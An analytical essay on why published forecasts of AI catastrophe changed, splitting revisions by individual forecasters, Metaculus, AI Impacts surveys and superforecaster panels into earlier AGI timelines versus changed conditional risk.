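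The headline figures alone are enough to apply the ceiling test. Dividing Robins's 2025 forecast of 3.38% by his 85% chance of AGI gives a ceiling of 4%, so a new timeline alone could not have raised the forecast to 17.42%. But a reader with only these figures might wrongly assume that events had convinced Robins that AGI was four times as dangerous. His own estimate of the danger had hardly changed, and he had mainly stopped discounting it.

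The label "method" doesn't fit perfectly here, because the warnings from AI developers were new information as well as a reason to drop a discount. We also can't tell how much of the superforecasters' low number reflects doubt that AGI will arrive by 2050 and how much reflects confidence that it will be safe. Once Robins averages their number with his, the result can no longer be separated into a definite arrival probability and a conditional risk.

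Robins had begun to doubt the discount long before the 2026 post. In Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a debate published in July 2025, he starts at 3% and finishes at 8%. According to the episode's outline, the jump comes when he revises the discount factors. His August 2026 figure was roughly double the one he gave at the end of the debate and five times the one in his earlier post.

### Revisions with missing numbers

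Other forecasters have explained a revision without giving enough figures to divide it. Their reasons can still show which belief moved.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, apparently Lifland, shortened their AI timeline after an unexpected advance on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. They wrote that the shorter timeline should raise the probability of AI doom by 2100 "a bit". They expected to end up between 20% and 60%, but mostly because they were still working out their views about the risk, not because of the MATH result.

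Lifland's estimates from September 2022 show why the effect would be small. In a post for Samotsvety, the forecasting group he helped to found, he put the probability of AI takeover by 2100 at 35% and that of transformative AI by then at 80% (Samotsvety, 2022). These figures imply a takeover risk of about 44% if transformative AI arrives by 2100. If that risk did not depend on the arrival date, becoming certain of arrival by 2100 would have raised his 35% estimate by at most nine points. The range from 20% to 60% is 40 points wide, so most of it had to come from uncertainty about the danger.

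The same post gives combined forecasts from 11 members of the group, with a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 and an 81% chance of transformative AI. The group offers only one set of these forecasts, so they can't show a revision, but they do show how forecasters can differ. Before joining, five of the 11 had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. Those five gave transformative AI a slightly higher chance, 86%, but put takeover at 14%. Dividing the chance of takeover by the chance of transformative AI gives a conditional risk of about 31% for the whole group and 16% for the five. These results are rough because they come from combined forecasts, but the five were clearly less worried about the danger and no more doubtful about arrival.

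Samotsvety also reports a 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI if AGI is developed by 2070. Comparing this with the 31%, which also assumes that advanced AI arrives, puts takeover at about four fifths of the total risk, although the two questions use different dates and slightly different definitions of advanced AI. Using the 25% instead would put the share at about two thirds, but that figure also allows for the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive.

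A LessWrong user called Mako reported that language models had led them to expect AI sooner but to lower their probability of doom. Mako thought such models would probably work out what people mean by "good" before they could seriously deceive anyone or escape. Mako gave no figures, but conditional risk must have fallen, because arrival by a given date became more likely while doom became less likely. If, for example, the chance of arrival by some date had risen from 50% to 70%, the risk by that date could fall only if conditional risk dropped by more than about 29%.

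In another LessWrong comment, from 2023, a writer who is almost certainly Daniel Kokotajlo explains why he had become somewhat less pessimistic. He calls *What 2026 Looks Like* "my" scenario, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* names Kokotajlo as that scenario's author. Prominent researchers had begun to warn about extinction, the public and elites had taken the warnings better than he expected, and AI companies were calling for regulation. AI progress was almost exactly on the path he had predicted in 2021, so he had no reason to change his timeline. He still expected doom by default, but one of the bad futures he feared now seemed less likely.

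A reader replied that the same events had made them *more* pessimistic. Much of their hope had rested on AI stalling before it reached human level and on humanity handling the danger unusually well, and both now looked less likely. The first change concerns when AI arrives, while the second concerns conditional risk. Kokotajlo answered that he had decided by 2021 that both outcomes were very unlikely. He had little hope left to lose from either, so his fear could fall after the same news that increased the reader's.

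*My AI vibes are shifting*, apparently by the forecaster Nathan Young, describes lowering a forecast of catastrophe from 5% to about 1%. The reasons given are about governance, AI companies' revenue and public opinion, not when AGI will arrive. One reader complained that it wasn't clear why these reasons led to such a large fall. A later timeline could explain the whole fall only if it cut the chance of AGI arriving by the forecast's end date by four fifths, for example from 90% to 18%.

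However, a fall like that does not require surprising evidence. Someone at 5% could, without contradiction, be about 96% sure of later dropping to 1%, if they would become certain of catastrophe the other 4% of the time. A doubling from 5% to 10%, by contrast, can be at most 50% likely in advance. Carlsmith argues that people who think catastrophe is unlikely should generally expect to become less worried as evidence comes in, unless they are in the traveller's position.

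The table gives each belief's contribution in percentage points where the published figures allow, and otherwise only its direction. The figures for Carlsmith are calculated as if "over 10%" meant exactly 10%.

| Forecaster | Change in figure | From arrival | From conditional risk | From method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 to 2022 | 5.1% → 10% | None on his account, at most 3.1 | 4.9 on his account, at least 1.7 | None stated |
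| Robins, between versions of the 2025 post | 2.76% → 3.38% | None | 0.6 | None |
| Robins, 2025 to 2026 | 3.38% → 17.42% | 1.1 | Less than 0.1 | 12.9 |
| Lifland (apparently), after the MATH result | Expected to rise "a bit" | Up | Undecided | None stated |
| Mako | Fell | Up | Down by more | None stated |
| Kokotajlo, 2023 | Fell | None | Down | None stated |
| Reader replying to Kokotajlo | Rose | Up | Up | None stated |
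| Young (apparently) | 5% → about 1% | None stated | About −4 | None stated |

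## What changed when the Metaculus crowd doubled its estimate?

Between June 2022 and September 2023, Metaculus forecasters doubled their estimate of the risk from AI. Their estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that cuts the human population by at least 10% within five years, rose from 3.06% to 6.16%. Their estimated chance of near extinction, in which the population also falls by at least 95% within 25 years, rose from 1.56% to 3.39%. Forecasts of earlier AGI probably explain some but not all of this increase, and part may come from a change in who was forecasting.

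### Three questions multiplied together

The 3.06% and 6.16% figures were calculated by multiplying forecasts on linked questions in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, not forecast directly. One question, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), covers catastrophes from any cause. Forecasters also estimate how likely AI is to be the cause if such a catastrophe happens, and how likely an AI catastrophe is to reduce the population by 95% or more. Multiplying the first two probabilities gives the risk of an AI catastrophe, and multiplying the result by the third gives the risk of near extinction from AI.

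*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, does the first multiplication with the forecasts of the time and gets 13.2%. The same method works for other dates:

| Forecasts from | Any catastrophe | AI's share | 95% fall if AI is the cause | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Near extinction by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 11.1% | 7.5% |
| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 50% | 13.2% | 6.6% |
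| Latest (October 2025 to June 2026) | 35% | 25% | 26% | 8.8% | 2.3% |

The latest figures, 8.8% for an AI catastrophe and 2.3% for near extinction, are medians of everyone's answers. The 2022 and 2023 figures came from a separate Metaculus forecast, which gave more weight to people with good track records, corrected for poor calibration, and tended to be much lower. In one comparison covering all causes, the ordinary medians implied a 12.2% chance of near extinction by 2100, while the weighted forecasts implied 3.7%. The 8.8% is therefore not evidence that forecasters have become more worried about an AI catastrophe since September 2023. The 2.3% is more informative because it is below the 2023 figure, even though ordinary medians are usually higher.

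Dividing the estimated probability of near extinction from AI by that of an AI catastrophe gives 51% in 2022 and 55% in 2023, so beliefs about how deadly an AI catastrophe would be had hardly changed. Forecasters had not become more worried about catastrophes in general either. The risks from the six other causes in the series, which include nuclear war and engineered pathogens, added up to 6.6% in 2022 and 6.5% in 2023. Only the AI estimate doubled, although the estimate for nuclear war rose by about half and the one for biotechnology fell by about a third.

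### When the crowd expected AGI

Metaculus has two AGI questions, an easier one about "weakly general" AI and a harder one about "general" AI. Both require a single system to pass a list of tests, and neither list matches what most people mean by AGI. One reader of Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) warned that AI had already almost solved the four tasks in the question discussed there, which was apparently the easier one. The reader also warned that solving those tasks would not be enough to automate all human work.

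McAleese recorded a median of 2041 in August 2022, which fits the harder question. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the medians for both questions at the end of October 2022. By July 2023, the forecast for the easier milestone had moved to January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The later values come from Metaculus itself.

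| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | | 2041 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | |
| August 2025 | | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | | June 2033 |
| 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The expected dates had already become much earlier by June 2022. Leong reported in April that the median had dropped by six years to 2036, probably because of several new research papers. In another Metaculus question, which closed that month, 81 participants predicted the AGI date that the platform's top forecasters would give on 1 July. Their median answer was May 2035, but the top forecasters gave June 2030. The June 2022 risk figure should already have reflected this news, unless people were slow to update their forecasts of catastrophe.

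About 85% seems a reasonable estimate of the chance the Metaculus crowd gave AGI by 2100 in June 2022. The crowd's 2041 median does not give this figure, so the estimate is based on other groups' forecasts. Hadshar lists Samotsvety's forecasts from January 2023 as 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, which puts their median at about the same date as the crowd's. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, mostly expected AGI later, but their median chance of AGI by 2100 was still 75% among superforecasters and 87% among AI experts. The tournament's question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed.

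A starting probability of 85% for AGI by 2100 is far too high for earlier arrival alone to explain the doubling. Under the ceiling test with a flat risk schedule, the crowd would have had to start at 50% at most for arrival alone to double its catastrophe figure, and at 46% at most to produce the rise in its near-extinction figure. It already gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2041. Starting from 85%, even certainty that AGI would arrive by 2100 would have raised the catastrophe figure only from 3.06% to 3.6%.

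Earlier AGI would also have added little to the estimate by leaving more time for a catastrophe before 2100. In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the date of an AI catastrophe, if one happens this century, was April 2036, with a 75% chance of it coming by the end of 2051. The median date for AGI was then June 2033. Forecasters evidently expected any catastrophe to come fairly soon after AGI, so even if AGI arrived in the early 2040s, there would be enough time for one before 2100.

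### How much a new timeline could add

Earlier arrival could have raised the estimate more if the crowd thought early AGI was especially dangerous. By early 2025, the crowd's risk estimates fell more sharply with later arrival dates than they had before. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* recorded conditional risks at that time of 50% for AGI arriving in 2025–2030, 29% for the 2030s, 12% for 2040–2060 and 8% for 2060–2100.

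We can apply this schedule to a timeline for June 2022 and to two later timelines that stand in for September 2023. We invented the 2022 weights to fit a median of about 2041 and an 85% chance of arrival by 2100. The later timelines follow the quartiles that Metaculus published in August 2025 and in 2026, with some guesswork about dates after 2040. In Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the August 2025 forecast gave a 75% chance of arrival by December 2041 and only a 1.4% chance of arrival after 2199. The 2026 timeline probably exaggerates the change because it includes almost three more years of AI progress.

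| AGI arrives | Conditional risk | June 2022 | August 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 50% | 20% | 36% | 42% |
| 2030–2040 | 29% | 28% | 34% | 38% |
| 2040–2060 | 12% | 22% | 16% | 11% |
| 2060–2100 | 8% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| **Arrival by 2100** | | **85%** | **94%** | **96%** |
| **Risk from AGI by 2100** | | **22%** | **30%** | **34%** |

The totals are several times higher than the 3% to 6% in the catastrophe series, so only the ratios between them are useful here. The new timelines multiply the risk by 1.4 or 1.5, well short of 2. To double the risk on this schedule with a new timeline alone, the crowd would have needed to put about 72% on AGI before 2030 and the rest on the 2030s, but even the 2026 forecast puts only about 42% before 2030.

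The midpoint split turns these multipliers into shares of the 3.1-point rise in catastrophe risk:

| Schedule and later timeline | Growth from timeline | Growth left over | Points from timeline | Points left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, August 2025 | 1.1 times | 1.8 times | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Steep, August 2025 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Steep, 2026 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.9 | 1.2 |

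The top of this range depends on the invented weights. If the crowd had put only 12% on AGI before 2030 in June 2022, and correspondingly more on the 2030s, the timeline's share in the last row would rise to 2.2 points. But that row combines the steepest schedule with a timeline from three years too late. A fair range for the timeline's contribution is 0.5 to 2 points, or about a sixth to two thirds of the rise. That leaves 1.1 to 2.6 points for higher conditional risk and any other changes.

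### Forecasts that do not fit together

Answers to a question about the aftermath of AGI might show whether the crowd had come to think AGI was more dangerous. The nearest such question is *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), which opened too late to show what changed between 2022 and 2023. Its later forecasts do show that the crowd can come to expect AGI sooner while thinking extinction less likely to follow it. The forecast probability of extinction was 7% in early 2025, 2% that October and 1% in Metaculus's 2026 listing. Between the last two readings, the median date for general AI moved about two and a half years earlier.

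In October 2025, the forecast for *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) was 2%, the same as the forecast for extinction within five years of AGI. The two forecasts had conflicted earlier that year, when the crowd gave a 7% chance of extinction within five years of AGI. The crowd also considered AGI before 2095 very likely, so its forecasts implied at least a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. If AI would be the cause, the chance of AI reducing the population below 5,000 also had to be at least 6%, but *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* recorded a forecast of 2%.

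The conflict with the schedule of risk by arrival date is much larger. Some of the gap is justified, because an existential catastrophe can leave many people alive. But Arepo collected Metaculus forecasts in March 2024 and listed about a 48% chance that AGI arrives by 2100 and kills more than 95% of people, next to a 2% chance of human extinction by 2100. For both to be right, about 24 out of 25 such disasters would have to leave survivors in 2100. Yet forecasters on another Metaculus question gave a 22% chance of extinction within 20 years if the population falls below 400 million, about 5% of its present size. Applying that 22% to Arepo's 48% gives a nearly 11% chance of extinction, more than five times the 2%.

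A single person with these beliefs would contradict themselves, but few people answer all the questions. About 1,700 people had forecast on *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) by November 2025, when its median was 1%. Only 76 had forecast on whether AI would reduce humanity below 5,000, and only 44 on whether extinction would follow a fall below 400 million. In one tally of the catastrophe series, the shares forecasters gave the seven possible causes totaled 132%.

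Medians can also hide strong disagreement. When the below-5,000 question on Metaculus had 44 forecasters, their median was 1% but their mean was 19.1%, so a minority must have thought the outcome very likely. When opinion is this divided, a few answers can shift the median a long way. The median estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% fell from 68% with 226 forecasters to 45% with 241. The middle half of the later answers ranged from 13% to 86%.

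The median Metaculus forecast of AI's share of catastrophes fell from 36.9% to 30%, while the number of forecasters rose by only four, from 380 to 384. Either some existing forecasters changed their answers, or so few answers were near the middle that a few new ones could move the median by seven points.

### Scoring and survival

Some of the inconsistency may come from poor incentives. Metaculus awards points for accurate forecasts, but most people who forecast on a question about 2100 will be dead before they can earn any, and a correct forecast of extinction will never earn any. One user wrote, half in jest, that the best strategy on the extinction question was to enter the lowest possible probability.

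A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted this comment as a reason not to defer to Metaculus on such questions. Another replied that the strategy makes little sense even for someone who wants points. They put a 6% chance on Metaculus existing in 2100, a 1% chance on the user being alive then, and a 15% chance on the user still caring about the points if both were true. Together, these estimates give the user about a one in 10,000 chance of enjoying the reward, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the points. A third reader thought the user was somewhat more likely to be alive.

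The reply shows that gaming a forecast for 2100 would be irrational, but some people may do it anyway. In a separate discussion, one active Metaculus forecaster thought that several people who joked about betting low were serious and enjoyed feeling clever for gaming the system. The person who made the one-in-10,000 estimate also accepted that the argument for betting low might have some force on questions with nearer dates, where users could expect to collect their points.

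Bad incentives are more likely to distort the level of a forecast than its growth. If everyone had entered half their true probability in both 2022 and 2023, the published figure would still have doubled. Incentives could explain the doubling only if they had become less distorting in between, for example because more people who cared about accuracy joined.

Two markets on Manifold, where people trade on predictions, show how hard it is to separate the effect of traders' incentives from the effect of who is trading. In early 2025, one market put the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2030 at 5%, while a very similar one by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put it at 13%. People who bet on extinction can't collect if it happens, but Yudkowsky's market was due to close before anyone could know the answer, so its traders could profit from a rise in the price. *Probability of AI-Caused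 Disaster* suggests that this may explain part of the gap, but also that people who share Yudkowsky's views may be more likely to find his market.

### New forecasters or changed minds

It is unclear whether the Metaculus estimate doubled because forecasters changed their minds or because new ones joined. A reader of Leong's post raised the same question when AGI dates fell in April 2022, asking whether forecasters with shorter timelines had joined. The number of forecasters on that question had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. The reader argued that both explanations would be equally informative in a market with real money, but that on a forecasting platform the change might reflect only who was taking part. Another reader suspected that alarming papers and posts had drawn many people to the question, and could not tell whether they had thought carefully or panicked.

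A similar effect could have occurred in the catastrophe series. It had a little over 3,000 predictions by June 2022 and about 5,000 by September 2023, so up to two fifths of the total came in the 15 months when the estimated risk from AI doubled. Some of the new predictions were probably updates by existing forecasters. But if they all came from newcomers, who had two fifths of the weight in a simple average, and the original forecasters stayed at 3.06%, the newcomers would have needed to average only 10.8% to raise the combined figure to 6.16%. That rise would not have required anyone to change their mind about AI's arrival or its danger.

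Metaculus gave more weight to forecasters with long track records, which may have limited the effect of newcomers. Still, changes in existing forecasters' estimates of conditional risk account for at most the 1.1 to 2.6 points left after allowing for earlier AGI dates, and could account for almost none of them if enough worried people joined. Turnover could also explain some of the 0.5 to 2 points assigned to the timeline, since newcomers may have expected AGI sooner than existing forecasters did.

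## What changed when expert surveys and panels were repeated?

Between 2022 and 2023, machine-learning researchers' median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median probability that such machines would turn out extremely badly for humanity stayed at 5%. AI Impacts ran both surveys and asked about arrival and danger separately, so readers don't have to infer either belief from the probability of a catastrophe by a fixed date.

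### Researchers' answers in 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 738 of them (17%) replied. In October 2023 it added four venues, offered a $50 reward and received 2,778 replies (15%). Each person answered only a random selection of the questions.

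Respondents to the arrival question estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, assuming science continues without major disruption.

The main risk question begins: "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then say how positive or negative they expect "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run" by dividing 100% among five outcomes, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Their answers therefore estimate the risk if HLMI exists, with no end date.

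| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance of such machines | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed steady, but the mean moved. It rose by five points between 2016 and 2022, when the expected arrival date hardly changed, then fell by five points over the next year, when the date moved 13 years earlier. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance also fell that year, from 48% to 38%. Grace and colleagues found that the mean for extremely good outcomes fell slightly too, so respondents had not simply become more optimistic.

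The median may also change little when opinions change. In 2023 it was exactly 5% among academics, among people in industry, and among respondents from Asia, North America and elsewhere. Many people probably choose 5% as a round number for a small but real chance, and the median can stay there even if many of them revise their answers.

A different team surveyed researchers in 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, gives a median probability of 2% and a mean of 7% for an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts warns against comparing these figures directly with its own results, because Zhang's team reworded many questions and changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence. But the team questioned some of the 2016 respondents again and found no significant average change in when they expected high-level machine intelligence.

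### The risk by 2100 implied by a steady 5%

We can combine the 5% with the researchers' arrival dates to calculate the risk of catastrophe their answers imply by a given date. The research group Epoch AI lists the 2022 forecast as a 12% chance of arrival by 2030, 40% by 2050 and 74% by 2100. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the 2023 forecast as 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. We estimated the 2023 values in the table from those points. The calculation assumes that any catastrophe follows arrival immediately.

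| By | Arrival, 2022 survey | Arrival, 2023 survey | Implied risk, 2022 | Implied risk, 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 12% | 18% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.5 times |
| 2050 | 40% | 53% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 1.3 times |
| 2100 | 74% | 78% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 1.05 times |

Moving the median date 13 years earlier adds only 0.2 points to the risk by 2100. Rounded to a whole number, the risk is 4% in both survey years. The increase is small because most of the shift in probability was from the second half of the century to the first. The chance that the machines arrive after 2100 or never fell from 26% to 22%.

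The means give a different result because mean conditional risk fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The implied risk by 2100 was therefore 14% of 74%, or 10.4%, in 2022 and 9% of 78%, or 7.0%, in 2023. Under the midpoint split, earlier arrival added 0.5 points and lower conditional risk subtracted 3.8. The implied risk therefore either rose very slightly or fell by about a third, depending on which average we use for conditional risk.

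How we average the arrival dates matters less for the risk by 2100 than for the risk by earlier years. Grace and colleagues averaged respondents' probabilities for each year and reported the questions about tasks and occupations separately. Adamczewski combined the two questions and took the median respondent, which gave a 20% chance of arrival by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Using these dates would lower the implied risk by 2050 from 2.7% to about 1%, but leave the risk by 2100 at about 4%.

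Using only the occupations question would make a larger difference. Its median date moved from 2164 to 2116, and its chance of full automation by 2100 rose from very roughly 30% to just under 50%. With the danger held at 5%, the risk by 2100 would have grown by about half. However, the tasks question is the better match because the risk question uses its definition.

Grace and colleagues found little sign that the new venues caused the 13-year shift, since the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML held much the same views as the rest. The form of the question had a larger effect. Respondents asked for the probability by set years put a 50% chance 34 years away, twice as far as those asked for the year at set probabilities. But even 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37. More puzzlingly, the dates for 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing a hit song, moved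 only one year earlier on average.

The undated question about extinction or disempowerment, which doesn't assume that the machines will exist, had a median answer of 5% in both years, and the mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. Only 149 people answered it in 2022, so the margin of error on the change in the mean is almost four points either way. A version about people's inability to control AI had a median of 10% in both years.

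AI Impacts asked the 100-year version only in 2023, when 655 people answered it, so there is no change between surveys to split into earlier arrival and greater danger. The new timeline would probably have had too small an effect on this rolling-window risk to notice, because the forecasts from both years give about a four in five chance that the machines arrive within a century.

These are the latest results AI Impacts had published from the series by January 2026. The newest survey item on its blog was then a methodology Q&A from October 2025. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, also treat 2047 as the median from the most recent large expert survey. The respondents answered in autumn 2023, before three years of further AI progress.

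### Superforecasters in 2022 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has questioned superforecasters about AI catastrophe twice, almost four years apart. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October, and participants discussed their forecasts in teams and wrote down their reasons. Hadshar gives the median probabilities from 88 superforecasters that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Robins's 2026 post on p(doom) uses newer superforecaster medians, apparently from the May and June wave of the institute's LEAP survey.

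| AI catastrophe by | 2022 tournament | Reported for 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10 times |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 0.88% | 1.2 times |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 2.4% | 1.1 times |

A tenfold rise in the forecast risk of catastrophe by 2030, with almost no rise in the risk by 2100, fits what we would expect from the horizon comparison if forecasters thought AI would arrive sooner but barely changed their estimate of how dangerous it would be once it arrived.

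But the 2026 figures are second-hand and may be conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the wave gives median forecasts of AI catastrophe only for experts, and only under slow or rapid progress to 2030. The superforecaster figures closely resemble the experts' answers for slow progress, which were 0.08%, 1% and 2%. This could be a coincidence, since superforecasters gave much lower risks than experts in 2022, but Robins's figures could also assume slow progress.

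The difference would change the conclusion. Suppose that superforecasters give rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress the other 80%, and that rapid progress raises their risks by the same factors as it raises the experts'. Their overall risks would then be:

| If the reported figures assume | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular pace | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Slow progress | 0.33% | 1.6% | 4.3% |
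| Rapid progress | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The risk by 2100 was 2.13% in 2022, and since then it could have stayed about the same, doubled or fallen by more than half. In every row, the risk by 2030 grows by a much larger factor than the risk by 2100, which still suggests an earlier timeline. Only the first row supports the conclusion that conditional risk stayed nearly steady.

Even if the figures are unconditional, the AGI forecasts support that conclusion better for 2100 than for 2050. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster in the tournament gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in LEAP's spring 2026 wave gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median arrival year of 2047 if it did. Those two figures imply a chance of about 40% by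 2047 and perhaps 42% by 2050.

| | Chance of AGI, 2022 → 2026 | Catastrophe, 2022 → 2026 | Catastrophe ÷ AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 20.5% → 42% | 0.73% → 0.88% | 3.6% → 2.1% |
| By 2100 | 74.8% → 80% | 2.13% → 2.4% | 2.8% → 3.0% |

For 2100, both the chance of AGI and the conditional risk are almost unchanged. The chance of AGI by 2050 roughly doubled. If the conditional risk had held steady, the chance of catastrophe by 2050 would also have doubled, to about 1.5%, but it rose only to 0.88%. Under the midpoint split, earlier arrival raised the chance of catastrophe by 0.6 points and lower conditional risk reduced it by nearly 0.5 points. If these medians describe the same people, they now think AGI by 2050 is considerably less dangerous than they did in 2022.

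A delay between AGI and catastrophe doesn't easily explain the gap. With a ten-year delay, the risk by 2050 would depend on AGI arriving by 2040, and the chance of that has probably grown by an even larger factor. Forecasters might instead now expect a longer delay than before, which would lower the risk by 2050 without making AGI safer in the long run.

Superforecasters do seem to expect long delays, at least for extinction. In a survey after the tournament, 78 of them gave a median 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070, and 3% by 2200. Two thirds of the risk through 2200 therefore falls after 2100. Their estimates also depended heavily on AGI's arrival. When the same people made no assumption about AGI, they had given AI a 0.225% chance of causing extinction by 2100, less than a quarter of the 1% they gave when assuming arrival by 2070, though the wording of the two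 questions differed slightly.

### Other explanations for the tenfold rise

The two groups of superforecasters were not the same people, and differences between panels can produce a strikingly similar pattern. Since nobody will know for decades whether the longer forecasts were right, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. The 16 superforecasters who did this best gave lower risks than the whole group:

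| AI catastrophe by | Best 16 at reciprocal scoring | All 88 superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 10 |
| 2050 | 0.46% | 0.73% | 1.6 |
| 2100 | 1.82% | 2.13% | 1.2 |

The larger group's figure is ten times the smaller group's for 2030 but only 1.2 times for 2100, although both sets of forecasts date from 2022. The smaller group may have expected AGI later. The pattern would then still reflect a difference in timelines, but it would be a difference between people, not a change in anyone's views. LEAP's superforecasters could differ from the tournament's in the same way.

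The 2030 medians are also so small that rounding could account for most of the increase. People who think something is extremely unlikely tend to choose numbers such as 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. If the middle forecaster rounds to the nearest power of ten, 0.01% could mean about 0.003% to 0.03%, and 0.1% could mean about 0.03% to 0.3%. The true increase could then be anywhere from barely noticeable to nearly a hundredfold. Rounding affects the 2050 and 2100 figures less because forecasters gave them more precisely.

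The format in which people give very small probabilities can change their estimates enormously. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by the tournament's organisers in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in different formats. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million, and were much lower when they first saw example odds for other unlikely events. Superforecasters have more practice with probabilities and would presumably vary less, but even a small fraction of that effect could change their estimates tenfold. The tournament and LEAP used the same 10% threshold and five-year period for catastrophe, but a small difference in what counts as a death caused by AI, or in the examples shown beforehand, could still matter for a risk this low.

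The shrinking forecast period works in the opposite direction. A forecast for the end of 2030 covered just over eight years in October 2022 and four and a half by June 2026. If the superforecasters had spread their original 0.01% evenly over the whole period, about 0.0056% would have been left by 2026, and the new figure of 0.1% would be 18 times that. But they probably expected most of the danger near the end of the decade, so little of the original 0.01% would have expired by 2026 and the real factor would be closer to ten.

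Earlier AGI may not account for all of that increase either. To raise the 2030 figure tenfold with the same conditional risk, superforecasters would have had to raise their chance of AGI by 2030 from 1% to 10%. That seems high for people whose overall forecast for 2047 was only 40%. They may also worry more about AI that falls well short of AGI. In the 2026 survey, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Respondents most often expected it to involve cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. These events are far smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity, but the answers show that many forecasters expect serious harm from AI before AGI.

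There is better evidence that individual superforecasters came to expect more from AI, though it covers only nine months. LEAP asked its panel in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Among superforecasters who answered both times, the mean rose from 7.50 to 7.89, so new participants cannot explain the rise. But forecasters can expect AI to be more important without expecting it to be more dangerous, and the question was not about when AGI will arrive.

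Different definitions of AGI also make the 2022 and 2026 dates hard to compare. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the world as profoundly. In the tournament, the median forecast had been a higher 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050, twenty years earlier, that AGI existed. Superforecasters also gave a median date of 2060 for a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn a difficult video game.

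LEAP's 2026 definition, which concerns outperforming professionals at non-physical work, is closer to the labour definition than to Bostrom's opinion. If we compare it with the labour definition, the chance of AGI by about 2070 has risen from 13% to perhaps 60%, assuming superforecasters spread their dates much as LEAP's experts do. The risk of catastrophe by 2100 has hardly changed, so conditional risk would need to have fallen sharply. If we start from Bostrom's opinion instead, conditional risk has stayed almost level. The evidence for steady conditional risk therefore depends on which definition we choose and on unconfirmed figures for 2026.

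### The tournament's experts and the 2026 panel

AI experts in the tournament were much more worried than superforecasters. The 30 who answered gave median probabilities of 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100 for the same kind of catastrophe. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave medians of 2% by 2100 if progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Any weighted average of those two medians is below 12%, which might suggest that experts have become less worried about AI.

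But the two groups have different expertise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Of the 277 who answered its second wave, 63 were computer scientists, 57 were industry professionals, and 157 were economists or researchers at policy think tanks (LEAP, 2025). The tournament's figures of 0.35%, 5% and 12% come only from specialists in AI.

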